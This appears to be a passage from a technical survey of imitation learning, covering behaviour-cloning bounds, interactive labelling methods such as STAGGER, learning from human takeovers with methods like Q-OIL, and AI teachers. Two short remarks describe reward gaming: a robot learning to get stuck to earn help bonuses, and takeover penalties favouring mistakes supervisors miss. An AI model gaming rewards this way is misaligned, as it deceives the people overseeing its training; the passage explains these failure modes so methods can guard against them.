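Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that under certain conditions they do. They study behaviour cloning with log loss, which adds up log(1/π(a|s)) over all recorded states and actions. Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to the expert's action, so the loss is low when the policy considers the expert's actions likely. Suppose the expert always acts the same way in the same state, and the expert's policy is one of the B candidates. With n recorded runs, the learned policy satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

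J(π) ≤ J(π*) + 8R log(2B/δ)/n,

where R is the highest possible total cost of a run. If every step can cost up to 1, R equals T, so the bound grows in proportion to the length of the run instead of its square. If only the final result counts, R is 1 and the length drops out.

The reason is easiest to see for policies that never act at random. If a candidate departs from the expert at some point in a share p of the expert's runs, the chance that none of n recorded runs exposes it is (1 − p)^n. So with probability at least 1 − δ, the data rule out every candidate for which p is above log(B/δ)/n. A surviving policy departs from the expert equally often on its own runs, because the two follow the same path until they first differ. Departing adds at most R to a run's cost. With a million candidates and 95% confidence, this simplified count gives about 1,700 recorded runs to bring the extra cost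 down to 1 in the running example.

Foster and colleagues also prove that asking the expert questions during the learner's runs cannot improve on this in general. They construct a task with two candidate policies and a recovery cost of 1 in which every method, interactive or not, has an extra cost of at least order T/n.

Real experts and learners can violate the conditions in several ways.

- If no candidate matches the expert, the bound for cloning can again grow with the square of the run's length.
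- If the learner trains a separate policy for each step, log B grows with T, and DAgger has the better bound when recovery is cheap.
- If the expert sometimes acts at random, the extra cost may shrink only like 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many runs. In the worst case, interactive methods are no faster.

The last of these results assumes that the learner should copy the expert's slips too. If the learner should instead do what the expert intended, slips in the recordings can make cloning exponentially worse than asking the expert.

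The expert in the experiments was a trained program, and the learner had the same network design, so it could in principle copy the expert exactly. Longer runs did not noticeably increase the loss of reward on a simulated walking task or an Atari game, but they did on a task of closing brackets in the right order, because longer sequences needed a more complex policy.

### Counting labels instead of runs

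Foster and colleagues count runs, so labelling all 100 steps of a run counts the same as labelling one step. Li and Zhang count labelled states instead. Their method, STAGGER, collects one label per run, which avoids collecting many similar labels from the same run.

Let C be the number of recorded actions that take the expert as much effort as one interactive label. STAGGER has the better guarantee if C is well below R/u, which is 50 in the running example. The 1,700 recorded runs contain about 170,000 actions, while STAGGER needs about 4,000 labels for the same target. By these bounds, interaction takes less effort if C is below about 42. If a mistake can ruin the whole run, u equals R and the advantage disappears.

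C could easily be that high for a person. A driver who supplies five actions a second records 50 in ten seconds. Someone who sees one image from the middle of an unfamiliar run might need ten seconds to work out what is happening and give one label. Li and Zhang also don't count the robot's time, although 4,000 labels from separate runs require 4,000 runs.

STAGGER was tested on four simulated movement tasks with trained programs as experts. On several tasks, it matched or beat cloning with half as many labels, though the gains were smaller on the easier ones.

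A hybrid method, WARM-STAGGER, starts with recorded runs and discards every candidate policy that contradicts them. It then queries the expert to choose among the rest. Li and Zhang illustrate the benefit with a path along the edge of a cliff. The expert occasionally ends up on a safe slope and has to get back to the path. A wrong move on the slope leads to a rest area that the expert never visits.

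- A cloned policy gets stuck in the rest area, because no recording shows how to leave it.
- A learner that starts with questions alone keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn much.
- The hybrid learns the edge from recordings and needs only a few questions to learn how to leave the rest area.

In a simulation, the hybrid with 800 recorded actions learned much faster than a learner using either source alone with the same total number of labels. With only 200 recorded actions, the hybrid still had to explore the cliff edge first.

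The theoretical version of this method discards any candidate policy that contradicts the recordings, so a single slip by a human expert would permanently eliminate the right policy. To tolerate slips, the learner would have to lower the candidate's weight instead.

What the learner can represent also matters. Viano and colleagues compare three cases.

| What the learner can represent | Recorded runs only | With questions on its own runs |
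|---|---|---|
| Expert's policy | Enough | Enough |
| Only the expert's value function | Not enough in general | Enough |
| Only the reward for each step | Not enough in general | Not enough in general |

Unlike the value function, the reward does not show which actions lead to rewarding states.

The guarantee for their method, OVI, is far from practical. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, it requires 10^18 questions in the running example, or 10^10 for a variant that reuses labels. In their experiments, OVI needed far fewer questions and gave good results after ten rounds of labelling. Cloning and DAgger also did well when the learner's network was as large as the expert's.

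### Learning from success and takeovers

Methods that only imitate the expert will copy any error the expert makes consistently, even if they need few labels. Reinforcement learning can correct such an error if the developer can measure success. A takeover can also be evidence that something went wrong, even if the person's correction is poor. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes RLIF, an existing method that penalises the robot when a takeover begins and does not assume that the correction is nearly optimal.

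Zhang and colleagues combine the two signals. Their robot earns 10 points for success and loses 1 for the step just before a takeover, so one needless takeover matters much less than success. Because people's timing is erratic, the same action can have very different results in different runs. The learner therefore estimates a range of results for each action and chooses the action whose bad results are least bad. Zhang and colleagues report a success rate 22% higher than RLIF's.

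Blaming the last step before a takeover may be a mistake, though. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) recorded 24 training runs in which eight people supervised a simulated robot. The robot's latest action was hardly worse just before takeovers than at other times. People tended to step in after progress had stalled or reversed over several steps. *Res-HIL* (2026) spreads the penalty over several steps before a takeover, with the heaviest penalty on the last. It also penalises only the first few takeovers in each run, so that the penalties do not outweigh success.

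The participants' corrections scored lower than full human demonstrations on a trained model's estimate of each action's long-run reward. The corrections also often followed a different strategy from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the other side. Copying them closely could leave the policy caught between two strategies.

Teegavarapu and colleagues therefore give the robot a bonus for the steps under human control, as a hint about what to try. A simple bonus could teach the robot to get stuck in order to receive help, because reinforcement learning credits earlier actions for later rewards. Their method, Q-OIL, keeps one value estimate with the bonus and one without it, and uses only the second to pass credit back to earlier steps. As takeovers become rarer, the robot's behavior depends less on the bonus and more on the task reward. Q-OIL achieved 10–50%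 higher success than competing methods in simulation and on real robots.

*Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) proposes a method that copies human corrections in states where they are reliable and uses learned values elsewhere.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also tested whether simulated supervisors are a good substitute for people in experiments. They ranked six learning methods by their success with human supervisors and with each of three kinds of simulated supervisor. The simulated supervisor that stepped in when progress stalled produced the same ranking as the human supervisors. Those that reacted to single bad actions or stepped in at random matched the human ranking less well. The comparison covered only six methods, and the team had tuned the best simulated supervisor on human data, but the result is still a reason for caution about methods that researchers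 have compared only with simulated experts.

Success signals also have weaknesses. *MILE* (2025) notes that most methods that combine reinforcement learning with takeovers need some information about the reward. A person or a trained classifier often has to judge success, and either can make the same mistake every time. If a passenger prefers a longer gap to the car ahead, the passenger's opinion may be the only measure of success.

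A penalty for takeovers also favours mistakes that the supervisor does not notice. A reward for success corrects this only if those mistakes make the task fail.

### AI teachers

An AI teacher can take over much of the supervision. In *UniIntervene++*, an AI agent decides when to step in, which action to take and when to return control, while a person remains available as a safety backup. The agent does not get tired, but it learns alongside the robot's policy, so its corrections can change during training and the assumption of an unchanging expert may still fail.

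A program that always gives the same answer in the same state passes every repeat test, even in states where that answer is wrong. AI inspectors can have similar blind spots. The Siemens system missed failures when the camera could not see the task clearly, and reviewing the same video again would probably not reveal them.

Comparing an AI teacher's labels with a person's can reveal errors that neither would find alone. Suppose there are two possible actions, the AI is wrong in 5% of states, the person slips in 10%, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 14% of the labels, which a second person can review. Both are wrong on only 0.5%, and these errors go unnoticed because the answers match. If the AI learned from the same person's labels, it may have copied that person's stable errors, and the calculation no longer holds.
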